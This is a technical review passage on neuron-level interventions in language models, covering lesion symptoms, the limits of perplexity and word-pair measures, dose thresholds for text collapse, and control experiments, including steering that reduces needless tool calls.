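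Across the 2,528 lesions, the models produced 112,426 scored outputs of up to 80 tokens, in response to 20 prompts to describe a scene, answer a simple question or repeat a phrase. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each output for 21 symptoms. It found at least one in 59.4% of outputs after damage to the feed-forward block and 56.8% after damage to attention. The most common were repetition loops, at 43.4%, and going off topic, at 39.4%. Meaning was unclear in 14.4%.

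The intact models had many of the same symptoms, so these rates don't measure how much damage the lesions did. The next table compares damaged and intact models on the prompts that asked for longer text. Each figure is the average percentage of outputs with a given symptom of that type.

| Type of symptom | Damaged models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning, wrong or invented words | 4.3 | 4.4 |
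| Missing function words or endings, simplified sentences | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| False starts, halting text | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Misshapen words | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, fixed phrases, going off topic | 33.4 | 32.3 |

On average, the lesions barely increased repetition, partly because the average includes mild lesions and lesions in roughly the last third of the layers, which had almost no effect. Another reason is that small models often repeat themselves even when intact under greedy decoding, which Roll and colleagues used without a repetition penalty. Researchers who report loops after an intervention should therefore also report how often the intact model loops under the same settings.

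The severe cases failed in different ways. Removing the whole gate matrix from the first layer of Gemma 3 made the model write only "the", over and over. This lesion is an extreme case of deactivation, because setting the first factor of each gated product to zero holds every neuron in that layer at zero. A lesion to an attention matrix made the model repeat "The boy is pushing the girl." Another attention lesion produced strings of unconnected words, and a different gate lesion made the model call a cutting tool a "kneec". After some lesions the grammar was intact, but the model described things that were not in the scene.

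Symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Grammatical symptoms such as missing endings were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while problems with meaning were most common after damage to the first half of the network. False starts and misshapen words were most common when the damage was about 60% of the way through the network. Larger models were harder to damage. At 7 billion parameters, lesions to one layer caused no detectable symptoms, but removing 25% of the gate weights in several layers together caused loops in 41% of outputs.

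The classification of symptoms is rough. For six symptoms that were more common after feed-forward damage, agreement between the automatic scores and human experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Roll and colleagues repeated some tests, setting weights to their average instead of zero, and got similar results. This is a weak check because the average is very close to zero. The replacement values were only 0.2% of the size of the weights they replaced.

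Mixing languages is a typical result of changing language neurons, as in the answer about Everest that Tang and colleagues report, but it is not among the 21 symptoms. A likely cause is that the intervention leaves two languages almost equally probable, so small differences from token to token decide which one the model uses.

### What perplexity misses

Researchers most often measure fluency by giving the finished text to an unaltered model and calculating its perplexity. This catches many kinds of nonsense, but it rewards repetition. Suppose the damaged model writes "The boy is pushing the girl." five times. If the scoring model gives the seven tokens of the first sentence a typical probability of 0.1, the perplexity of that sentence is 10. By the second copy the pattern is obvious, and each token might have a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the whole text is then

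$$\exp\Big(\frac{7\ln 10 + 28\ln(1/0.95)}{35}\Big)\approx 1.7$$

By this measure, the loop is far more fluent than the single sentence. Real scoring models behave the same way. *Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating a whole text two, three or four times lowered its perplexity. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low perplexity for loops that models produced on their own. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) changed models' internal activations and scored the resulting text with Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity did not match coherence, probably for this reason.

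Perplexity can also make fluent text look damaged when its style is uncommon. "Where are you going?" and "Whither goest thou?" are both well formed, but a model trained mostly on modern text assigns the second a much lower probability. If typical probabilities per token were 0.2 and 0.01, the perplexities would be 5 and 100. A researcher who had successfully steered the model towards Shakespearean English could mistake the high perplexity for severe damage. Comparing the output with human-written text in the same style would show how much of the increase comes from the style. Text length also affects perplexity, so the samples should be about equally long.

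The other common method is to run the *altered* model on a fixed human text and see how well it predicts each word. Loops can't lower this kind of perplexity, because the model doesn't write anything. But the model also never has to continue from its own mistakes, so the measure misses errors that build up. Perplexity can also rise because the intervention worked. For example, a model made more likely to write informally should be worse at predicting an encyclopedia. Perplexity on held-out text is therefore better for detecting unintended damage on unrelated material than for judging whether the steered text reads well.

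Standard tests of ability can miss a loss of fluency. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards six personas, such as "evil" and "humorous", by adding vectors to the residual stream. For five of the six, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5%, even when the steering was strong enough to make the text incoherent. In Qwen, perplexity rose about equally whether they amplified or suppressed a persona, although coherence fell much faster when they amplified it.

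### Word pairs and reference texts

A simple way to detect loops is to calculate the share of distinct word pairs, which is the number of different pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. Five copies of "The boy is pushing the girl" contain 29 pairs, only six of them different, so the share is 0.21. An ordinary text of 30 words would score close to 1. Macocco and colleagues found that an even simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, tracked fluency ratings better than perplexity did. Both measures fall as texts get longer, because common words recur, so the samples being compared must also be of equal length.

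These measures ignore whether the words make sense together, and a random list of words gets a perfect score. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the share of distinct pairs $D$ with perplexity:

$$\text{fluency-diversity rate}=\frac{D^2}{\ln(\text{perplexity})}$$

The table applies this to four texts of about the same length. The loop's perplexity comes from the calculation above, and the others are invented.

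| Text | Perplexity | Distinct pairs | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary modern prose | 10 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| One sentence five times | 1.7 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Random words | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Good Shakespearean prose | 100 | 1.00 | 0.22 |

Both kinds of broken text get lower combined scores than both kinds of good text. But the Shakespearean prose still scores only half as high as the modern prose, because the combined score can't adjust for style.

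BLEU, which scores a text by the word sequences it shares with a reference text, avoids some of these problems. It counts a sequence no more often than the reference contains it, so looping doesn't raise the score, and random words rarely match longer sequences. But BLEU works only where a reference exists, mainly in translation, and a lower score can mean worse grammar, a wrong meaning or just different wording.

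### Model judges and human judges

A language model can consider style and meaning when it rates a text. Macocco and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model rate fluency as 0, 1 or 2, then rated about 1,200 of the same texts themselves without knowing which method had produced them. The model and the humans gave the same fluency rating in 85% of cases, and in 1% one gave 0 and the other gave 2. The kappa between them was 0.62. On a separate set of 30 texts, the human raters had an average kappa of 0.82 with each other across all the qualities they rated. The model is therefore reliable enough to compare methods over many texts, but less reliable for a single text or a small difference.

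The instructions to the judge matter as much as the choice of model. Izawa and colleagues told their judge to score coherence by clarity, lack of confusion and absence of made-up facts. One of their personas was supposed to make up facts, so successful steering would lower its coherence score even if every sentence was well written. The coherence ratings of Chawla and Dhiman's distant character had a similar problem. Rating the trait, the fluency of the sentences and their relevance to the prompt separately would avoid this. The instructions should also not reveal which intervention is being rated.

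Human judges remain the best check on whether a text reads naturally, but they are slow and expensive, and they need to know the language well. Machine translation, which Tezuka and Inoue used for some of their languages, is a poor substitute because it may correct grammatical errors without anyone noticing, making the text look more fluent than it is.

A reasonable evaluation would combine several of these measures on the same generated texts:

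- The share of distinct word pairs would catch the loops that perplexity rewards.
- Perplexity under an outside model would catch the jumbled words that word pairs miss, provided that human text in the target language or style serves as the baseline.
- Automatic language identification, applied sentence by sentence, would find mixtures of languages.
- A model judge would rate fluency, trait and relevance separately, and fluent speakers would check a random sample of its ratings.

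Perplexity on unrelated held-out text also helps detect damage elsewhere. The unaltered model should take the same tests with the same decoding settings, preferably without a repetition penalty. In one of Roll and colleagues' tests, sampling with such a penalty removed all the loops in models with a damaged gate matrix, even though the weights were still damaged.

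## How strong can an intervention be before the text collapses?

An experimenter can strengthen an intervention by changing more neurons or by pushing each neuron harder. Either way, the intended trait usually gets stronger at first, but at some point the text breaks down. In one small model, the limit was between 1,000 and 10,000 neurons, or 0.5% to 5% of its neurons. When only one neuron was changed, text in most models collapsed once the push was about one and a half times as long as the residual stream vector, but fluency can suffer well before that.

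### Changing more neurons

Kojima and colleagues repeated their unprompted writing test, varying how many neurons they fixed at their median values for the target language. They also used BLEU to score the texts in that language against sample texts. In the 564-million-parameter XGLM, the share of texts in the target language generally rose up to about 1,000 to 10,000 fixed neurons. Beyond that, quality fell, and eventually the classifier no longer identified the texts as being in the target language. They report the same pattern for the other languages and models.

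Their German samples from XGLM, which has 221,184 neurons by their count, show the stages. There are only a few samples at each dose.

| Neurons fixed | Share of the model | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% | English, Bulgarian and Japanese, much as without the intervention |
| 20 | 0.01% | One German question, the rest mostly English |
| 200 | 0.1% | All German, mostly grammatical |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | German with more errors, including a sentence that starts in English |
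| 20,000 | 9% | German words with little grammar; one sample repeats "gesch" to the end |
| 200,000 | 90% | A row of opening brackets |

The text at 20,000 neurons is useless, but its words are still mostly German, so a classifier might count it as a success. The BLEU scores don't fully correct for this. They leave out every text the classifier rejects, which probably makes strong interventions look better than they are.

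Larger sets of neurons are also less specific, because Kojima and colleagues add neurons in order of how well they detect the language. The 20,000th is a much poorer detector than the 200th. With 90% of the neurons held constant, the text so far can have little influence on the next token, which would explain the row of brackets. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show how much of the damage comes from the number alone, but Kojima and colleagues did not report such a test.

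### Pushing one neuron harder

Raising one neuron's activation by 10 may do nothing in one layer and ruin the text in another. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu proposes a unit of dose that allows for this difference. If the experimenter adds $t$ to a neuron's activation, the neuron's output vector $v$ changes the residual stream vector $r$ to

$$r' = r + t\,v$$

Later layers rescale the stream to a standard length before using it, so it affects them mainly through its direction. Liu therefore measures the effect of a dose by alignment, the cosine of the angle between $r'$ and $v$. Alignment is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when the stream points along $v$.

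Before the intervention, $r$ and $v$ are usually almost at right angles, as unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions tend to be. The vectors $r$ and $tv$ then form the two short sides of a right-angled triangle, and $r'$ is the long side. The alignment is the length of $tv$ divided by the length of $r'$:

$$\text{alignment}=\frac{t\,|v|}{\sqrt{|r|^2+t^2|v|^2}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $|r|$ gives a simpler form:

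$$\text{alignment}=\frac{g}{\sqrt{1+g^2}},\qquad g=\frac{t}{B},\qquad B=\frac{|r|}{|v|}$$

$B$ is the increase in activation that makes the push as long as the residual stream vector. Liu calls $B$ the coherence budget, and $g$ is the dose measured in these budgets. A dose of one budget turns the stream by 45 degrees, giving an alignment of 0.71. At small doses, alignment rises almost in proportion to the dose, but it then levels off, reaching 0.83 at 1.5 budgets and 0.95 at 3.

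In six models, measured alignments matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that the vectors start out nearly perpendicular, but the rest of the match follows from geometry and would hold whatever the model wrote. For a few neurons, the alignment starts as high as 0.36, so the formula needs a correction.

A fixed increase in activation can be misleading because the budget differs between layers. Suppose $|v|$ is 1.5 and an experimenter adds 60 to the activation. In an early layer where $|r|$ is 20, the budget is 13.3, so the dose is 4.5 budgets and the alignment is 0.98. In a late layer where $|r|$ is 200, the dose is 0.45 budgets and the alignment is 0.41. The first dose would almost certainly destroy the text, while the second might steer it. As in this example, residual stream vectors vary about tenfold in length across the layers of the models Liu studied.

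At very high alignments, later layers receive nearly the same input from the stream, whatever the text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the extreme case for vectors added at every token. As the push grows without limit, the scores for the next token come to depend only on the direction of the push and not on the prompt, so greedy decoding would choose the same token every time.

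### When does control come before collapse?

As the dose rises, the behaviour flips at one alignment and the text collapses at another. An intervention can steer the model and keep the text coherent only if the flip comes first, which Liu calls the control-window law.

Suppose $|r|$ is 60 and $|v|$ is 1.5, so the budget is 40. If the behaviour flips at an alignment of 0.30, the required dose is

$$g=\frac{0.30}{\sqrt{1-0.30^2}}\approx 0.314,\qquad t=0.314\times 40\approx 12.6$$

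If the text collapses at 1.5 budgets, the limit is $t=60$, where the alignment is 0.83. Any increase in activation between about 12.6 and 60 should therefore change the behaviour and leave the text coherent. If the text collapses at 0.31 budgets, the limit is $t=12.4$, just below the increase needed to change the behaviour, so control fails. These two thresholds are so close that a small error in either could reverse this conclusion.

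The law is close to a definition, as Liu acknowledges, because "coherent control" just means that the behaviour has changed and the text has not collapsed. It is useful only if one can predict the thresholds. The next table gives the measured thresholds for four neurons that control harmless behaviours. The figures in brackets are approximate doses in budgets.

| Effect | Model | Alignment at the flip | Alignment at collapse |
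|---|---|---|---|
| English answers become Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 (0.34) | 0.84 (1.5) |
| Addition becomes multiplication | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 to 0.4 (0.31 to 0.44) | 0.84 (1.5) |
| Addition becomes multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 (0.33) | 0.84 (1.5) |
| Simple sums become "mathematically impossible" | Qwen3.5-2B | about 0.6 (0.75) | not reached |

The arithmetic neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, neuron 13312 in layer 19, gives the clearest result because a program can check the answers exactly. Past an alignment of about 0.3, the model answers "3+4=" with "3 × 4 = 12". The answers start to fail at about 0.75, and at 0.90 no answer is a correct product.

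Ten random neurons from the same layer, with similar budgets and equal doses, never made the model multiply; it kept adding correctly. The arithmetic neuron made the model multiply even when the prompt contained worked examples of addition, so it does more than strengthen a hint in the prompt.

The dose needed for a flip depends partly on how much text one reads. For the language-switching neuron described earlier, half of the answers had switched to Chinese after 96 tokens at an alignment of 0.20, and at the first token at 0.28. For the arithmetic neuron, no dose made a product appear within the first six tokens. At effective doses it typically appeared at the eighth, so an experiment that looked only at the next token would have missed it.

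Unlike the switch to Chinese, the change to multiplication mostly did not last after the intervention stopped. Between 8% and 33% of answers still showed it.

### How predictable is the collapse?

Liu first pushed 24 random neurons in each of six models and later added two more models. Liu counted the text as collapsed when the share of distinct word pairs fell below 0.30. The participation ratio in the table measures how widely the residual stream vector's length is spread over its coordinates. A value near 1 means one coordinate accounts for almost all of the length.

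| Model | Average dose at collapse (budgets) | Alignment at that dose | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.43 | 0.82 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 0.83 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.62 | 0.85 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.65 | 0.86 | 18.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.79 | 0.87 | 184 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1.1 |

The averages for the seven models are very close, but individual neurons vary more. In the Qwen and Llama models, the standard deviation was about a third of the average, so some neurons probably cause collapse near one budget and others near two budgets.

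Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to its low participation ratio. If a residual stream vector has length 60 and one coordinate has magnitude 58, the remaining coordinates have a combined length of only about 15, yet they would have to carry most of the information about the text. A push of 0.31 budgets has length 18.6, enough to overwhelm them. The explanation is plausible but rests on one model. Phi also has a fairly low ratio but is not fragile, and the correlation across the eight models, 0.67, is not statistically significant.

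Gemma-3 also rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the stream, which limits what one neuron can contribute. When Liu set the activations of four Gemma neurons to values as extreme as 80 and −80, the alignment never exceeded 0.19 and the text stayed coherent. Adding the output vector directly to the stream avoids this limit, but the text then collapses at an alignment of about 0.30. Setting an activation and adding an output vector are therefore equivalent in the Qwen and Llama models but not in Gemma-3. According to Liu, Gemma-2 has the same kind of rescaling. This may be one reason why, in the translation test by Rahmanisa and colleagues, amplifying French neurons in Gemma-2 worked much less well than naming French.

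In a stricter test, Liu predicted the collapse thresholds of 15 more neurons in five models before pushing any of them. The predictions used the models' weights, one pass over ordinary text and the typical collapse dose for each model family. They differed from the measured alignment by 0.14 on average, and by about 0.07 in the first 80% of the layers.

Alignment changes slowly at high doses, so an error of 0.14 in the predicted threshold produces a large error in the predicted dose. If the predicted threshold is 0.83 and the real one is 0.69, the text collapses at 0.95 budgets instead of 1.49, so the safe dose is about a third smaller than predicted.

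Liu also predicted whether each neuron would allow coherent control, and was right for 11 of the 15. Always predicting "yes" would have been right for ten. The weak point was the flip threshold, which Liu could only guess from the type of behaviour. Liu guessed 0.45 for nearly all the neurons, but the measured values ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. None of the 15 neurons controlled language or arithmetic, so the forecasts are untested for those behaviours.

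Two of the four wrong verdicts were for neurons near the end of the network. No dose changed the behaviour before the text collapsed, perhaps because too few layers remained for the intervention to take effect. Under the criterion Liu set in advance, a neuron that never responds does not count against the law. This is consistent with the law's wording, but it means that a forecast can fail without counting against the law.

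The account covers one neuron at a time, but its geometry suggests what might happen with many. If $|r|$ is 60 and each neuron in a layer adds a vector of length 3, one neuron adds only 0.05 budgets. When vectors point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number, so 900 neurons would add a vector of length 90, or 1.5 budgets. Fewer neurons would be needed if their output vectors pointed in similar directions. Moderate changes to many neurons could therefore be as disruptive as an extreme change to one, but Liu did not test whether the text collapses at the same threshold when sets of neurons are changed.

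### Fluency falls before the text collapses

Text can become quite repetitive before it counts as collapsed, so the collapse threshold is a poor guide to how much steering a reader would tolerate. Three copies of "The boy is pushing the girl" have a distinct-pair share of 0.35 and would still pass Liu's test. The text would fail with a fourth copy, which lowers the share to 0.26.

In Chawla and Dhiman's distant-tone experiment, Qwen3.5-4B's coherence scores had already dropped at 0.3 budgets, partly because some replies avoided the topic. The model's text collapses at 1.65 budgets on average.

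Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied how the damage grows at lower doses. They steered with differences of means instead of single neurons. For small doses, they showed that the loss in predictive accuracy grows with the square of the dose:

$$\Delta\text{loss}\approx c\,\kappa^2$$

Here $\kappa$ is the multiple of the direction that they add, and $c$ depends on the model and the direction. If a dose adds 0.01 nats of surprise per token, doubling it adds about 0.04. This is because training has already brought the model close to its best predictions, so a very small push in either direction makes little difference. The proof assumes a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In tests on eleven real models, the loss was also U-shaped around zero, then levelled off at high doses, as expected once the output no longer depends on the prompt.

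The same theory predicts that, as the dose rises, most words related to the trait become more likely at first and then less likely, because a few words take up most of the probability. It also predicts that unrelated words peak earlier, so there should be a range of doses in which the model favours the trait but still has many words to choose from. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real models, although the best dose varied with the prompt. Steering sometimes failed because punctuation, rather than a word related to the trait, became the most likely token.

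One suggested way to choose the strength of an intervention has two steps. The first is to find the highest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and is not dominated by a few tokens. The second is to choose, below that limit, the strength that produces the most of the target trait with an acceptable loss in predictive accuracy. This narrows the search, but researchers still have to test several strengths.

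The form of the breakdown affects where the limit appears to be. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the perplexity of text at a weak dose with its perplexity at a dose ten times stronger, and describes three patterns:

- Some models stayed coherent. In Gemma-2 2B, perplexity even fell slightly, to 0.9 times its value at the weak dose.
- Small Gemma-3 models fell into loops such as "contentment contentment", which also had low perplexity.
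- Others became incoherent. Qwen2.5 drifted into Chinese with a perplexity above 2,400, and Llama 3.2 reached 1,870.

A researcher who measured only perplexity would miss the collapse in Gemma-3 and think higher doses were safe. Counting distinct word pairs also fails to detect repetition in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Liu found that the share of distinct pairs was always 1.0 for Chinese text and counted distinct characters instead. Without that correction, repeated Chinese characters would have looked like a successful switch of language.

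The limit also depends on the direction of the push, as in the persona experiments by Izawa and colleagues. Pushing a single neuron in the wrong direction can make the text collapse without ever changing the behaviour, so Liu measures the flip in behaviour and the collapse while pushing in the same direction.

### Why gradients can miss controlling neurons

Gradients are accurate only for small changes in activation, and the doses that flip a behaviour are large. Let $m$ be the score of the intended behaviour minus the score of the usual one, so that the behaviour flips when $m$ rises above zero. For a dose $t$, an approximation that includes curvature is

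$$m(t)\approx m_0+\alpha t+\tfrac12\beta t^2$$

The gradient is $\alpha$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. Suppose $m_0$ is −2 and the text collapses at $t=15$ for both of these neurons:

| Neuron | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Dose at which the behaviour flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0 | 20, after the collapse |
| Q | 0 | 0.05 | 8.9, before the collapse |

A gradient ranking puts P first and gives Q a score of zero, although only Q can control the behaviour. Liu argues that many controlling neurons resemble Q. Their output vectors are nearly at right angles to the direction that later layers use to choose the behaviour, so a small push has almost no effect, but a larger one changes how the later layers respond.

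The arithmetic neuron fits this description in part. Among 61 neurons, it ranked last by gradient and first by curvature. But curvature did not help find new neurons. Liu ranked 200 neurons in two Qwen models by curvature, and pushing the highest-ranked ones did not make the models multiply. Attempts to derive a general formula for the flip threshold from curvature also failed.

For the arithmetic neuron, a gradient taken at the next token also looks too early. Liu compared the total log-probability of the product with that of the sum before the model wrote anything. The push raised the product from 3.5 nats below the sum to about 0.4 below, but never above it. This comparison is rough because products tend to have more digits than sums. When the model wrote freely, it did give the product, probably in part because it first restated the problem as "3 × 4", which makes 12 the natural answer.

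Liu gives another, less convincing reason. Gradients favour neurons with long output vectors, and these have small budgets, so a given increase in activation brings the text closer to collapse. If $|v|$ doubles from 3 to 6 while $|r|$ stays at 60, the budget falls from 20 to 10. But the activation needed to flip the behaviour also halves, so the ratio between the two stays the same. A long output vector can therefore inflate a neuron's rank without making control harder.

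Gradients are sometimes the better choice. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), an earlier paper by Liu and two colleagues, compared them with a search based on differences in activation between contrasting prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 50 neurons chosen by gradient methods had an effect of 43.4%, against 30.2% for the activation-based search.

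## How can a causal effect be told apart from general damage?

If a model's French gets worse after an experimenter switches off its French neurons, either those neurons help the model write French or the intervention harms everything it writes. Controls are extra comparisons that should give different results under the two explanations. Each control rules out only some alternatives, so a convincing experiment needs several.

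| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matched random neurons, equal in number and in spread over the layers | Damage that any intervention of this size in these layers would cause | The chosen neurons may be important for all text |
| Untargeted traits, such as other languages | Harm to the model as a whole | Harm to traits that nobody tested |
| Opposite interventions, such as deactivating and amplifying the same neurons | Damage that moves the trait the same way whatever one does | Whether the model normally uses these neurons for the trait |
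| Several doses | An effect that appears only at one dose or only near collapse | General damage, which also grows with the dose |
| Several ablation values | An effect of the replacement value instead of the lost information | Harm that all the values have in common |
| Neurons chosen on separate data | Neurons that fit quirks of the texts used to choose them | Quirks that both sets of texts share |
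| Fluency compared at equal trait change | A method that looks gentle only because it changes little | The cause of the remaining damage |

### Subtracting the general damage

Suppose an experimenter switches off a model's French neurons and then, in a separate run, the same number of random neurons in the same layers. These are the perplexities on French and German text:

| Neurons switched off | French | German |
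|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 9 |
| French | 20 | 10 |
| Random | 9 | 10 |

It is best to compare the logarithms, which give the average surprise per token. Switching off the French neurons adds ln(20/8) = 0.92 nats in French. Switching off random neurons adds ln(9/8) = 0.12, so the French neurons do 0.80 nats more harm to French than random ones do. In German, both sets add ln(10/9) = 0.11 nats, so the French neurons do no extra harm there. The specific effect is the extra harm in French minus the extra harm in German:

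$$(0.92-0.12)-(0.11-0.11)=0.80$$

About 0.80 of the raw 0.92 nats is therefore specific to French. If switching off the French neurons had raised German perplexity to 15, the extra harm in German would have been 0.41 nats, and the effect specific to French would have been only 0.39 nats.

The calculation assumes that general and specific damage add up, which is less likely for large interventions. It also uses only one random set. If other random sets added from 0.05 to 0.70 nats in French, a raw effect of 0.92 would be much weaker evidence of specific damage.

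### Needless tool calls

In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) used several of these controls on models that can call tools such as search engines. These models sometimes make a needless call when the prompt offers no tool or only one that is irrelevant to the request.

Ke and colleagues ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the residual stream, calculated as the size of each neuron's activation times the length of its output vector. They took the top 3% on prompts where the model made a needless call and the top 3% on prompts where it correctly made none. In each layer, they averaged the chosen neurons' combined contribution over each group of prompts and used the difference between the two averages as a steering direction. The experiment therefore tests directions built from thousands of neurons (13,440 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3),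 not the effect of any single neuron.

They built control directions in the same way from random neurons, using the same number in each layer. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the models made needless calls when no tool was available, and the percentage on which they correctly made a needed call.

| Qwen3 model | Needless, unaltered | Needless, chosen neurons | Needless, random neurons | Needed, unaltered | Needed, chosen neurons | Needed, random neurons |
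|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 11.4 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 86.7 |
| 4B | 53.4 | 11.4 | 58.0 | 75.6 | 71.1 | 75.6 |
| 8B | 9.1 | 1.1 | 8.0 | 95.6 | 91.1 | 93.3 |
| 14B | 42.0 | 2.3 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.1 | 69.8 |

Ke and colleagues report that steering with the chosen neurons removed 79% to 100% of needless calls. For prompts with no tool, the range calculated from the table is 79% to 95%. Steering with random neurons mostly had little effect, but it removed 43% of needless calls in the largest model. This can happen because random neurons may carry part of the difference between the two groups of prompts, and the control directions also come from that difference. Ke and colleagues therefore describe the control as a test of which neurons to choose rather than a strict no-effect baseline.

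A single random set of neurons can be misleading. In the 4B model, the random set in the table slightly increased needless calls. But when Ke and colleagues drew five random sets and doubled the dose, needless calls fell to 32% on average, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Changing the chosen neurons at the same dose cut them to only 1%.

Needed calls also fell in all four models, so the directions seem to control how readily a model calls tools, whether or not it needs them. In Gemma-3-4B, an extreme case, steering reduced calls to irrelevant tools from 5% to zero, but also reduced needed calls to zero from an already low 8%.

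Steering a model in opposite directions gives better evidence that the effect is not just general damage. At the strongest settings, pushing the 4B model one way eliminated needless tool calls, and pushing it the other way raised them from 53% to 89%. General damage could easily stop a model from calling tools, because a call has to follow an exact format, but it would be much less likely to make the model call them more often.

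Ke and colleagues also tested whether neurons that predict a needless call help to cause it. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, which needed the activations of only 2 to 16 neurons to predict needless calls. But when they intervened on the neurons the probe weighted most heavily, the effect was not clearly different from that of intervening on control neurons (p = 0.238). If both groups of neurons had the same effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 24% of the time.

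The probe's neurons may still have some effect despite this result. The probe relies on far fewer neurons than the steering directions, which may partly explain why intervening on them had less effect. But random sets of neurons predicted the model's errors almost as well as the chosen ones, so information about the coming call is apparently available in many places, most of which may have little to do with causing it.

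Ke and colleagues' full method steers only when the probe predicts an error. In the 4B model, this reduced needless calls of both kinds from 27% to 3%. Steering equally often but on the wrong prompts left them at 24%. Steering in a random direction on the right prompts reduced them to 6%, but the model also made fewer needed calls than with the chosen direction. Much of the benefit in this model may therefore come from knowing when to steer.

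### Grammar, dose and ablation value

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* looked for units that help a model apply 67 rules of English grammar. The units are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons, but the same controls apply. Each rule had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. The researchers used half the pairs to find the 1% of units that differed most between the two kinds of sentence. They used the other half to test how often the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

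Separate halves are necessary because, among roughly 100,000 units, some will distinguish any set of sentences by chance. When the researchers chose units from each half independently, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the rule. When they repeated this using only grammatical sentences, with half arbitrarily labelled "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%, as expected by chance.

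The table shows the average loss of accuracy over seven models, in percent.

| Units changed | Replacement | Units chosen for the rule | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

With zero ablation of 1% of units, the chosen units did more than four times as much harm as random ones. Switching to mean ablation barely changed the harm from the chosen units (from 7.61% to 7.88%) but more than tripled the harm from random units, so the difference between the two shrank by about two thirds. The result for the chosen units alone would have looked like a successful replication.

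The replacement value may explain this, because the researchers describe the mean as a single number averaged over all units in all layers, which may be unusual for any particular unit. Since the two kinds of ablation are nearly the same in five of the seven models, the extra harm from random units probably comes mostly from the other two, GPT-2 and Gemma. Whatever the cause, the random control has to use the same ablation value as the main experiment.

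Damage that grows with the dose is weak evidence of a specific effect, because general damage grows too. In these results, raising the dose from 0.5% to 5% of units increased the harm from random units 13-fold and the harm from the chosen ones less than threefold. At the highest dose, most of the damage was general. A better test is whether changing the chosen units does more harm than changing random ones over a range of doses. But a sudden change at one dose doesn't count against a causal effect, because the output changes only when one token overtakes another in probability.

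The effects differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. When the researchers zeroed 1% of the units, accuracy fell by 20.9% in Gemma and 12.7% in Mistral, but by only 0.8% in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent. The evidence that these units matter for grammar is therefore much stronger in some models than in others.

### Comparing fluency at equal trait change

A weak intervention usually does less damage than a strong one, so comparing two methods at arbitrary doses can favour the one that has little effect. Suppose a model writes formally in 20% of its replies before any intervention. Method A raises this to 50% with a fluency score of 4.6 out of 5, and method B raises it to 80% with a score of 4.2. A is more fluent at these doses, but if raising its dose to reach 80% lowers its fluency to 3.9, B is the better method for anyone who wants that much formality.

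Lai and colleagues' style-transfer results need to be compared at equal style change, because the neurons chosen with LAPE did less damage than their own but also changed the style less. Deng and colleagues instead compared the strength of personality traits at roughly equal fluency. Random neurons rarely produce the trait at all, so the fair comparison with them is at equal dose.

### Harm to other traits

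Ablating a set of components can do much more harm than ablating a random set, even when the components are not specific to a task. Li and Subramani found this when they compared individual neurons with whole components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). They chose the components that mattered most for each of six tasks. For most tasks, ablating these components did more harm than ablating random ones of the same number and type.

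The components were nevertheless not very specific to any one task. Ablating those chosen for a task lowered accuracy on it by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating those chosen for another task, depending on the attribution method. The corresponding difference for neurons, described earlier, was 27 to 29 points. Comparison with random ablation alone would not have revealed this contrast.

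Mostly the same feed-forward blocks are important for every task. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components were listed as important for all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Ablating one block disables thousands of neurons at once, whatever their functions.

Li and Subramani ranked neurons separately for each example and kept those that were important in at least half of a task's examples. These made up only about 4% of the neurons that mattered in a typical example, compared with 78% to 89% for components. The neurons that are important for a task on average may therefore be only a small part of what the model uses in a given case. In a task where the model has to identify one of two people, switching off the selected neurons did not lower its accuracy.

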